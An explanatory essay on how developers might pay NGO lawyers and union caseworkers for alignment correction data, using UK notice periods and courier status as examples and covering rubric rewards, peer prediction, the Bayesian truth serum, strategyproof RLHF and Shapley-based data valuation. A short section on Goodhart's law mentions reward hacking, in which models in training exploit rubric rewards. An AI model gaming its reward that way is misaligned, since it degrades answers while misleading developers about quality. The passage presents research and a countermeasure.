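# Incentive design for civil society experts contributing alignment training data

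## What civil society experts correct and how rewards can change it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The developer then adjusts its behaviour using a much smaller set of human judgments about good and bad answers. Researchers call this second stage alignment training when the aim is to make the model act as people want. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the people who label data and rank answers supply the "human preferences" in this process, while managers and clients often choose which values to prioritise.

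Some of these judgments need knowledge that few annotators have. A labour lawyer at a legal clinic knows what an employer owes a dismissed employee, and a union caseworker knows how courier contracts work in practice. Both are civil society experts because their knowledge comes from professional or advocacy work in or alongside an NGO, union, legal clinic or community group. They can supply correction data, which pairs a faulty model answer with a better answer, a preference, or an explanation of the fault. Projects such as the Amplify Initiative and the Indian group Tattle have already worked with contributors of roughly this kind. Incentive design is the choice of what contributors get in return, and it matters because a reward can change what people submit, sometimes in ways the developer cannot see.

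### A wrong notice period

Suppose an employee in Leeds loses her job after seven and a half years and asks a model how much notice her employer owed her. The model answers four weeks. The legal minimum is seven. Under section 86 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the minimum depends on t, the employee's years of continuous service:

- one week, if t is at least one month but under two years
- one week for each year, if t is at least two but under twelve
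- twelve weeks, if t is twelve or more

Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Great Britain, counts only full years, so the extra half year adds nothing.

Four weeks is a plausible mistake because it is the correct answer in Ireland. The *Minimum Notice and Terms of Employment Act 1973*, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, gives four weeks to anyone with at least five but less than ten years' service. A lawyer who corrects the model therefore does well to record the rule (seven weeks), the source (section 86(1)(b)), the jurisdiction (England, Wales and Scotland) and the date of the check. She would probably add that the contract may give more notice but never less, and that dismissal for gross misconduct removes the entitlement.

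The date matters because employment law changes. According to RealBusiness' *Unfair dismissal after six months from January 2027* (2026), employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years from 1 January 2027. An undated correction on that neighbouring rule, written in December 2026, would be wrong within weeks.

### How a correction reaches the model

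The developer can use the lawyer's work in four ways. The simplest is as an example answer for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The developer gives the model the question and adjusts the model to make the lawyer's answer more probable. The model learns the answer's tone and caveats as well as the number of weeks.

The correction can also be used as a preference pair, which consists of the four-week answer, the seven-week answer and a mark that the second is better. The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. The pairs don't record why one answer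 is better, so if the lawyer's answers are always longer than the model's, the reward model may learn to favour length.

The lawyer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. Her criteria might be that the answer gives seven weeks, names the jurisdiction, and mentions the contract. A judge, usually another language model, checks each answer against the list, and the result becomes the training reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that this method clearly outperformed training on ratings along a single scale. Experts write each rubric once, and the judge can use it to grade many answers. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on prompts from a set of 402, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, and the judging cost about $12 in total. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to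 0.825 in the third, then fell. The task was following complex instructions, so the result is weak evidence about legal advice.

The form of a rubric affects what an expert can express. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number. For example, the criterion "gives seven weeks" fits a checklist, but "describes the courier's position fairly" does not.

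Finally, the correction can become a test item, which the developer keeps out of training and uses to compare versions of the model. It affects the model only through the developer's decisions about which version to keep or what to fix. An item that leaks into the training data stops working as a test, since the model may have memorised the answer.

### A correction that people can contest

Another question is whether a food courier who works through an app is an employee. The model replies that couriers are self-employed, and the same lawyer objects. British law has three main employment categories, which carry different rights. According to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, employees have full rights, "workers" have some, such as the minimum wage, and the self-employed have virtually none. The statutory notice periods apply only to employees.

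The best-known case gives the model some support. *Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee (2023)*, a summary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, covers a union's attempt to bargain for Deliveroo riders in part of London. The UK Supreme Court held that the riders had no "employment relationship" with the company under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to join a union. The judges considered an obligation of personal service essential to such a relationship, and riders had an almost unlimited right to send a substitute. Riders could also turn down orders and work for competitors. But the court weighed many factors and looked at how the arrangement worked in practice, so a courier under tighter control at another company might get a different ruling. Matthew Taylor, who reviewed this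 area of law for the government, found the definitions "so ambiguous only a court can fully understand the basic principles" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025).

The rules may also change soon. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade that is open until 8 January 2027, proposes a presumption of worker status and less emphasis on personal service. Even a valid right to send a substitute would then not necessarily rule out worker status, according to *Employment status*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted three that had done so by the day before the deadline in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and Stawiska (2026)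 put the final number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*.

The organisations that know couriers best also have their own aims in this debate. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Ending Bogus Self-Employment* (2026) uses the union's campaign phrase for the parcel companies' practice, and complains that the practice undercuts Royal Mail, which employs its staff directly. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) urges governments to adopt the directive. ETUC (2026), the European confederation of trade unions, tells its members to seek "the most worker-friendly platform work law that is possible". None of this is dishonest, and a union caseworker may have read hundreds of contracts that nobody at the developer has seen, but she mostly meets people for whom the arrangement has gone wrong.

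So two good lawyers could correct the model in opposite directions without writing anything false. One would open with the Supreme Court's ruling and the right to send a substitute. The other would open with the control some apps exercise, and suggest that the courier may be a worker whatever the contract calls him. Both lawyers draw on their expertise for the facts, but what each puts first depends partly on what they think the law ought to protect.

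The notice period correction is much easier to check than the courier one. Someone at the developer with no legal training can confirm the notice period in section 86 in a few minutes. The government's page *Redundancy: your rights* gives the same periods, and a short script could test a model on thousands of lengths of service. The courier question has no published answer to check against. The developer can pay a second lawyer to review it, but agreement may only mean that the two lawyers share an outlook, and disagreement does not show which of them is wrong, or whether either is.

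Splitting the answer into parts helps a little, because some parts can be checked. "The Supreme Court ruled that no courier is a worker" is a checkable error, since the appeal concerned Article 11 and one company's riders. The date of the consultation can be checked too. But a developer can get every citation right and still badly misjudge the emphasis, the choice between "self-employed" and "bogus self-employed", or how much to tell the courier about reforms that may never pass.

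### Rewards and four distortions

Developers can offer many kinds of reward, and a single project can combine several. Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from expert-written questions, used both prizes and authorship. The effects in the last column of the table are inferred from the terms of each reward, not measured.

| Reward | What earns it | Likely pull on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Wages (flat pay) | Hours or sessions worked | No reason to rush, but no extra reason to check |
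| Piece rates | Each accepted item | Quick and easy cases |
| Prizes | Beating other contributors | Striking cases; people who expect to lose stay away |
| Authorship | Enough accepted work to qualify | More academics; effort drops once a name is on the list |
| Certificates | Taking part | More people early in their careers |
| Grants to the organisation | An agreement with the NGO | Staff keep closer to the NGO's line |
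| A say over use | Membership of the group that governs the data | More people with firm views on AI |
| A better model | Nothing individual, since everyone benefits | Cases like those of the contributor's own clients |

The reward first affects who joins. An unpaid project will attract lawyers with free time and strong convictions, while a well-paid one may attract people who have never advised a courier. The group's views can therefore be skewed even if every submission is honest and careful.

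It also affects how much care contributors take. Say a developer pays £20 for each accepted item. If a hasty notice-period correction has a 50% chance of acceptance and a careful one 95%, taking care earns the contributor an extra £9 on average. In the courier case, a reviewer who cannot tell a careful answer from a hasty one accepts both at the same rate, so taking care earns nothing extra. Raising the fee to £40 would increase the reward for care to £18 in the notice-period case but leave it at zero in the courier case. So for contestable corrections, care has to come from professional pride, concern for the courier, or some better way of judging the work.

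Payment also affects which cases experts choose. At the same £20 per item, a lawyer who spends fifteen minutes on a question about notice periods earns £80 an hour. If the courier answer takes her two hours, she earns £10 an hour. A sensible person paid this way will submit answers about notice periods, and the developer will end up with a large, accurate dataset about questions that a free government page already answers. An audit, which is a second, independent check of a sample of accepted items, will not reveal the problem because nothing in the sample is wrong.

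The fourth distortion is strategic reporting, which means submitting something other than one's honest judgment to gain a reward or move the model. A contributor who thinks an answer about couriers deserves six out of ten, and expects others to mark it down, can give it ten to pull up the average. Someone who cares a great deal about how a model talks to couriers has a motive to exaggerate even when the project pays nothing, because influence over the model is one of the rewards.

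### When the measure becomes the goal

An obvious response is to pay for quality, but that requires a way to measure it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for raising it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. This happens because a measure of quality also depends on things other than quality. People have no reason to manipulate those things until the measure brings them money or rank. Then they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with quality.

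Suppose the developer pays contributors according to how much their corrections raise the model's score on a test of fifty questions about notice periods. A contributor who guesses what the test looks like can submit hundreds of near-copies of its questions with different lengths of service, which raises the score while the model still misleads couriers. Metric-based credit, meaning money, rank or recognition tied to a measured quantity, is safer when the measure is hard to predict and close to the real aim.

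Models in training can also exploit a measure, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in rubric rewards on medical questions. One precaution is to keep a second measure that carries no reward. The *Autorubric* experiment used a different judge model to grade fresh answers and test how far the gains depended on the judge that had supplied the reward. A developer could similarly check contributors' work from time to time on questions that carry no bonus.

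### Four views of a fair and useful reward

People who think about this problem hold roughly four positions, and much of their disagreement depends on whether they are thinking of a case like the notice period or one like the courier.

The first view is that expert correction is professional work and developers should pay for it. 80,000 Hours' *Data collection for AI alignment*, a career guide, describes the job largely as hiring contractors, setting their pay and incentives, and sorting them by how much the developer trusts them. On this view, an NGO lawyer with a waiting list of clients cannot spend her evenings working unpaid for a wealthy company, and a project that expects this will hear only from people who can afford it. A contract also lets the developer specify the task and reject poor work. Ziems and colleagues add that payment is a matter of fairness because data workers' contributions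 are "systematically undervalued and underprotected". However, a contractor follows the client's instructions, and in the courier case those instructions may settle the question on which the developer wanted independent advice.

Others would rely on mission and recognition. NGOs and unions already spend much of their time explaining the law to people who will never pay them, because they want those people to know their rights. A project can draw on that motive by giving them a model that is useful to their clients and public credit for their work. Supporters of this approach worry that a fee per item would turn a cause into a side job. But organizations with a mission also want particular outcomes. Tea Jarc, the confederal secretary who introduces ETUC's guide to the platform work directive, ends her introduction with "Read it. Use it. Win." Such commitment is a good reason to expect effort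 from unions, but it gives little reason to expect them to be neutral.

A third group wants to reward contributors for how much their corrections improve the model's answers, rather than for hours or good intentions. The developer can train the model with and without a set of corrections and pay according to the difference. The thousandth correction about notice periods would then earn almost nothing, while a correction on a neglected subject could earn a lot. This works best where a test has right answers. In the courier's case, someone must first decide what a better answer is, so whoever writes the test largely settles the dispute before anyone contributes.

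Supporters of collective control think the main thing at stake is the power to decide what counts as a good answer, which an individual gives up with each correction sold. They would place the data with a steward, an organisation that holds a dataset and decides its use on behalf of contributors. A steward could refuse a licence, set conditions, or insist that the model present both accounts of the courier's status. It would still have to decide who belongs. If a union runs it, couriers who prefer to be self-employed may have nobody to speak for them. In that case the developer will also have replaced many small biases with one organised position, though outsiders can at least identify that position and argue with it.

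## Formal models of honest reporting when no answer key exists

Economists have long studied how to pay people whose work the payer can only partly observe, and computer scientists now apply the same tools to the people who train language models. Their models address the risks that a contributor may spend her time on whatever pays best and that she may report something other than what she believes. Nobody designed these models for NGO lawyers, so they apply here only if their assumptions hold for such people.

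### Paying for one task among several

A fee per accepted correction steers contributors towards easy cases. At $20 per correction, a labour lawyer earns $240 an hour if each correction about notice periods takes her five minutes, but $40 an hour if each one about couriers takes half an hour.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general model of this situation. A worker divides her effort among several tasks at a personal cost C. The employer receives a benefit B from the work but sees only imperfect measurements of it. He pays her a fixed amount plus a bonus at rate α on each measured task. The worker dislikes risk, so the employer must compensate her for the chance that a measurement error cuts her pay.

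Let task 1 be the notice periods, which the developer can count, and task 2 the couriers, where it cannot measure quality at all. If the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate on task 1 is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour on each task to the developer. The subscripts on C mark second derivatives of the cost, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much time the worker takes away from the courier work for each extra hour on notice periods. In the denominator, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the size of the measurement error. A larger value of either reduces the bonus.

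This example ignores risk and assumes that an hour on notice periods is worth $100 to the developer and an hour on couriers $150. If the two tasks don't compete for the lawyer's time, the best bonus for notice periods is $100 an hour. If each extra hour on notice periods takes half an hour from couriers, the best bonus falls to $25. If it takes a full hour, the formula gives −$50, which in practice means no bonus.

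Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. In their example, a building contractor's punctuality is easy to measure but his attention to detail is not. Any bonus for punctuality leads him to put no effort into the detail, so a fixed wage is best even if he doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people enjoy work up to a point, and that on a fixed wage they don't care how they divide their time and so follow the employer's wishes. An NGO lawyer would plausibly do some work without a bonus, but she is less likely to be indifferent between tasks. If she joined to help couriers, she may spend her paid hours on them whatever the developer wants.

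A bonus works better when the developer can check quality or separate the tasks. In the model with two workers, one does the tasks that are easiest to measure, for strong bonuses, and the other does those that are hardest to measure, for weak ones. A developer could pay by the item for questions about notice periods and hire a few lawyers by the day for questions about couriers. It could also equalise hourly earnings by raising the fee for a courier correction to $120. But someone would then have to decide which questions are hard, and contributors would gain by making easy ones look hard.

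Another option is to assign the questions instead of letting contributors choose them. Holmström and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for bonuses, and their model predicts more restrictions where performance is hard to measure. They cite research on electronics companies which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits the model, though it doesn't show that the employed staff sold more or treated customers better. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how his own work shifted from pay for performance towards the many non-financial instruments that firms use.

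Flat pay removes the reason to avoid couriers, but to reward accuracy as well, the developer has to score answers that it cannot check.

### Paying for agreement

One way to encourage honest reporting without an answer key is to compare each person's answer with someone else's. In output agreement, two people answer the same question separately, and each receives more the closer their answers are. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, write the payment as h(d(a₁, a₂)), where d is the distance between the answers and h decreases with d. The best-known example is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. The game produced labels for more than a hundred million images.

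Paying experts to match a peer's answer punishes anyone who knows something her peers don't. Suppose an employee loses her job in February 2027 after eight months and asks a model whether she can claim unfair dismissal. She can, because the new qualifying period is six months. But if nine of a lawyer's ten peers have missed the change, and the developer pays $10 for matching a peer picked at random, the lawyer can expect $1 for giving the new rule and $9 for giving the old one. Raising the prize to $100 only widens the gap from $8 to $80.

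Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement draws out common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. A player who recognises a woodcock types "bird" because her partner may not know the species. Similarly, the lawyers may all know that employees need some minimum period of service, but an answer at that level, though true, would be of little use to the woman who lost her job.

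Formal models also show that no payment rule without verification can reliably elicit more than common knowledge unless it makes assumptions about what people know. Such a rule also can't exclude equilibria in which reports carry no information. For example, if contributors are paid for matching each other and all of them tick the first box on every question, anyone who gives a different answer because it is honest loses money.

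### Peer prediction

Peer prediction can elicit more than common knowledge by making such assumptions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the rule for product reviews and similar ratings. The rule treats each report as a forecast of what another person will say and pays according to how accurate the forecast is.

The payment uses a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster her highest expected score when she states her true beliefs. Let g be the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The three best-known rules are:

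- logarithmic: ln g
- quadratic: 2g minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes
- spherical: g divided by the square root of that sum

A contributor only has to give her answer. The developer calculates what someone with that answer should expect a peer to say, then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report.

In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so payment for matching would lead her to report a good experience. A buyer who has a good experience would put the chance at 71%. Under the logarithmic rule, the disappointed buyer expects a score of −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one, so honesty scores slightly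 better. The developer can multiply the scores by a positive number and add a constant to get reasonable payments, and honesty will still be the better choice.

The rule can also reward the lawyer for honesty if the developer has the right numbers. Suppose a lawyer who knows about the new qualifying period expects 10% of her peers to report it, while a lawyer who doesn't know about it expects 2%. The informed lawyer's expected score is about −0.33 if she reports the new period and −0.41 if she gives the old rule. At $12 per point, she earns about a dollar more by telling the truth.

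However, the developer would have to know these percentages in advance, and it might reasonably assume that lawyers keep up with the law. Suppose its table predicts that 60% of peers will agree with anyone who reports six months. The informed lawyer still expects only 10% to agree, so she now earns −0.88 for reporting honestly and −0.41 for reporting the old rule. The payment rule again rewards the mistake, and the developer could not detect this from the collected answers.

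Three other assumptions matter here:

- Contributors share the same starting beliefs, and the developer knows them.
- Once the truth is fixed, everyone's observations are independent draws from the same distribution. This describes diners at a restaurant well, but not a group in which one lawyer has read the new regulations and nine have not.
- The other contributors report honestly. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best choice if the others are honest, and it may be a poor choice if they are not.

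Miller and colleagues note that the problem becomes easier if the developer has some independent information to score reports against. An audit could provide it for the dismissal question. If the developer checks one answer in five and pays $50 for each checked answer that is right, an expert earns an average of $10 per answer for reporting honestly and nothing for reporting the old rule. No audit can provide such information about the overall emphasis of an answer about couriers.

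### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a rule in 2004 that doesn't require the developer to know anyone's starting beliefs. It asks each person for an answer and for an estimate of how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

answer score = ln(x / y)

Here x is the share of people who gave the answer and y is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions. For each possible answer, the developer multiplies the actual share by the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted share to the actual share, then adds the results. The total is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

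Prelec's proof assumes a large group with common starting beliefs, in which people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. For instance, people who like a film expect it to be more popular than people who hate it do. Because people who hold an opinion predict a higher share for it than others do, they expect it to be "surprisingly common" and can expect to do best by reporting it.

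Consider a large panel with the same split as before, in which 10% of the lawyers know the new rule. These lawyers predict that 10% of the panel will give it, and the other lawyers predict 2%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 2.3%. Under the truth serum, an informed lawyer therefore scores much higher by honestly giving the new rule (ln(10/2.3), or about 1.45) than by giving the old one (about −0.08).

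The method stops working if the mistaken lawyers have heard about the change and dismissed it. If a union has campaigned loudly on the new rule, for example, the 90% might now think that 20% of the panel will give it. The geometric mean of the predictions for that answer then rises to about 18.7%, so the new rule scores −0.62 and the old one 0.11. These beliefs violate Prelec's assumptions because holders of the minority view expect it to be rarer than their opponents do. But a specialist who knows how few colleagues share her view may well be in this position.

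The predictions can also help the developer choose an answer. In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues proposed selecting the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. In the first version of the dismissal case, this method selects the new rule even though 90% of the panel rejects it. Projects described on MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page apply the approach to medical diagnosis, chess, artistic judgments and political forecasts.

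In an NGO project, a developer might find only eight specialists in platform work, so one person's answer would noticeably change the share of experts giving each answer. Members of an organisation could also agree to predict little support for the answer they all plan to give, which would raise that answer's score but somewhat lower their prediction scores. For the courier question, the serum can at most elicit each lawyer's honest opinion, and those opinions may still differ.

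### Contributors who care about the model

All the rules so far assume that contributors want money. But some care more about influencing the model than about a few dollars.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study contributors of this kind in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on preference pairs. In the paper's model, k labellers each compare n pairs of answers. Every answer has a list of numerical features, and its value to a labeller is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. The developer estimates these weights from the comparisons and wants the behaviour with the highest average value across all labellers. A labeller misreports by answering as if she had different weights.

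The paper's simplest example has two labellers and two possible answers. As an illustration, the first feature could be the share of an answer about the control that some apps exercise over couriers, and the second the share about the Supreme Court's ruling on Deliveroo riders. Half of answer A is about control and half is about the ruling. Three quarters of answer B is about control and none is about the ruling. The first labeller cares only about control and the second only about the ruling.

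| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller, true | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeller, true | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| First labeller, as misreported | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labellers are honest, the developer picks A. The first labeller is indifferent to mentions of the ruling, but she can change the outcome by pretending to dislike any mention of it. The developer then picks B, which raises the first labeller's value from 1/2 to 3/4 and reduces the second's to zero.

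Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a much worse case, in which every labeller but one mildly prefers the same answer. The remaining labeller claims to care enormously about a feature that nobody values and only her favourite answer has. If the method lets her claim outweigh everyone else's real preferences combined, the total value can fall from nearly the maximum to almost zero. Labellers can make such claims through comparisons because the reward model infers how strong a preference is from how consistently they choose. A labeller who picks longer answers 98% of the time instead of 88% appears to rate them about four points higher than shorter ones, rather than two.

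Under a strategyproof method, no labeller could gain by misreporting, whatever the others did. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of labellers, so ten labellers could end up with a tenth of that value.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. It implies that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one fixed voter's favourite must always win. In a group of ten, that voter might value her favourite answer at 1 and her second choice at just under 1, while the other nine value her favourite at 0 and her second choice at 1. Her favourite would win with a total value of 1, although her second choice would have scored almost 10. Choosing the decisive voter by lottery doesn't remove the problem, since the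 bound also covers randomised methods.

### The median rule and its price

To do better than this, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers instead of the average.
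3. Score every possible behaviour of the model under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.
4. Choose the behaviour with the best of these worst-case scores.

The median limits how far exaggeration can move the result. If five labellers give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.22 and the median is 0.5. If the last labeller claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises to about 20 but the median stays at 0.5.

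Experts may still gain from misreporting because the developer only estimates the weights, and an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. The upper bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of ways the model could behave, not just good answers, since a misreport might push the model toward quite different behavior.

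The possible loss in quality is also bounded. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of labellers, k, grows, but the other is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. To hold the second part constant with ten times as many labellers, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons. That may be feasible for paid crowd workers, but not for caseworkers who can spare only an afternoon.

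The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. A short answer about couriers breaks this assumption, since each sentence about the Supreme Court leaves less room to discuss the control that apps exercise. The proof that the loss disappears in large groups relies on the median and the average converging, which is only safe to assume when opinion is roughly symmetrical. If 10% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it 0, the median is 0 and the average is about 0.1, however many labellers the developer recruits.

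Other researchers would use payments to keep influential contributors honest. Several proposals extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A legal clinic is unlikely to agree to pay because its feedback changed a chatbot's behavior.

### NGOs with a mission, and minority views

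An NGO fits this model in one important way, since it cares about what the finished system tells people. But the model leaves out professional duty and reputation, which may stop a lawyer from misreporting even when she would gain by it. In the model, labellers also judge a fixed set of comparisons, whereas NGO contributors often choose their cases and write their own answers. They can influence the finished system through their choice of cases without reporting anything false.

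The model also takes the group of labellers as given and assumes they represent the people whose preferences should count. Suppose five of nine labellers want less emphasis on the control that apps exercise and four want more. If a union enrols another two caseworkers who want more, the median labeller now wants more, even though everyone has reported honestly. Even with a strategyproof rule, the developer therefore still has to decide who should take part.

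Minorities can do badly under the median even when the group is representative. Suppose one labeller in ten works with migrant couriers and gives a weight of 5 to a warning about immigration status, while the other nine find it slightly annoying and give it −0.1. The average is 0.41, so averaging includes the warning, but the median is −0.1, so the median rule omits it. Because the median rule ignores how strong the one labeller's preference is, it limits the influence of strong, legitimate concerns as well as exaggerated ones.

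MaxMin-RLHF gives minorities more protection by maximising the value for the worst-off labeller. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeller can manipulate it towards her favourite answer by pretending that a compromise would leave her with nothing.

Some methods filter contributors before they combine any views. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing chatbot users pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from this formula:

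probability of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

In this formula μ is the share of choices that an attentive user would give to the stronger model. The developer drops users with low estimated attentiveness (η), and in Cai and Li's experiments such filtering improved the trained model. But if μ is 0.7 and the stronger model tends to repeat outdated employment law in better prose, a lawyer who notices might choose it only 54% of the time. Her estimated η would be 0.2 out of 1, and the developer could drop her as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when people ask about different things, which would help if the developer knew which users were employment lawyers.

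The dismissal case shows that the median can also preserve a factual mistake. Suppose nine lawyers give the six-month answer a weight of −1 and the informed lawyer gives it 1. The average is −0.8 and the median is −1, so the model gives the old rule either way. If she exaggerates her weight to 10, the average rises to 0.1 and the model gives the correct answer, but the median stays at −1. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but here exaggeration would have corrected the model. A better solution is to let her attach the regulation and its start date to her answer, so that the developer can look up the rule instead of relying on the lawyers' weights.

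## Formal models of credit for measured improvement in a model

The payment rules in the previous section score a contributor's answers. A developer can instead score the model and pay contributors for how much their corrections raise its score. This removes the need to compare experts with each other, but it requires a test of the model and a way to divide credit for an improvement among people whose corrections overlap.

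Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of employment law. Two legal clinics, A and B, each submit a set of corrections about notice periods, and A submits first. Either set alone raises the score to 70, and so do both together, because they teach the model the same rule.

### Three ways to divide ten points

The leave-one-out value of a contributor is the score the model would lose without her data. If V(D) is the score after training on the whole dataset D, then:

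leave-one-out value of i = V(D) − V(D without i)

For each clinic this is 70 − 70 = 0, so the developer pays nobody for a real improvement. The method requires one extra training run per contributor, so twenty clinics require 21 runs in total.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a contributor's average added value over all the orders in which contributors could have joined. A adds ten points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5, and so is B's. For n contributors the formula is:

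φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [V(S with i) − V(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other contributors, and s is the size of S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group joins before i.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply this formula to training data. They prove that, up to a constant, it is the only rule with three properties. Data that never changes the score gets zero value, two interchangeable contributors get the same value, and the value of data on a whole test is the sum of its values on the separate questions. Computing the formula exactly for twenty clinics takes about a million training runs, one for each of the 2²⁰ possible groups. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by shuffling the contributors, adding them one at a time, recording each gain, and stopping when the score is close to its final level. With 100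 shuffles, twenty clinics need at most 2,000 runs.

The developer could also pay by order of arrival. A would then earn all ten points and B nothing.

The table compares pay under each rule in points, with A's listed first. In the last two rows, neither set of corrections helps on its own. For example, A's corrections might explain which couriers are employees, and B's might state how much notice employees are owed.

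| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either set is enough | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Either is enough, and A submits a duplicate under a second name | 0 / 0 | 6.67 / 3.33 | 10 / 0 |
| Both sets are necessary | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 10 |
| Both are necessary, and A splits its set between two names | 20 / 10 | 6.67 / 3.33 | 0 / 10 |

Leave-one-out pays too little in total when contributions overlap and too much when they depend on each other. Overlap is probably the more common problem in large datasets. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release about research at MIT, reports that removing any single image from a large training set, or every image by one artist, often leaves the output unchanged, because the link between training data and output breaks down as datasets grow. If the output stays the same without an artist's work, leave-one-out pays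 that artist nothing.

### Credit without retraining

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without training the model again. For a correction z and a test question q:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns the right answer a low probability. ∇L is the gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. If the gradients for z and q point the same way, training on z should also improve the answer to q. H adjusts for how quickly the gradients change. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it.

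These approximations are coming to need less computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes reusable influence estimates for a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. It is less clear that the approximations are becoming fair. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those mentioning both Paris and France. They kept the facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, then looked at the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact. At best, 35% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact in one collection of texts, and 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the others mentioned one half, so they had some relevance. But a clinic that explained the rule on notice could lose credit to someone who had merely used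 the word "notice". Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation. In very small tests for *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), influence scores in several subject areas tended to rank the more useful data lower.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calculates Shapley-style credit during a single training run by treating each small update of the model as a separate game. To a first approximation, a correction's credit for an update is the learning rate (the size of the step) multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(q) · ∇L(z). The developer adds up the credit over all updates, which adds almost no time to training. The method assigned negative value to about 16% of a well-known collection of training texts, and the model learned faster without them. Training texts also received substantial credit on test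 passages that were complete rewrites of them, so a clinic can earn credit even if the model's answers don't repeat its wording.

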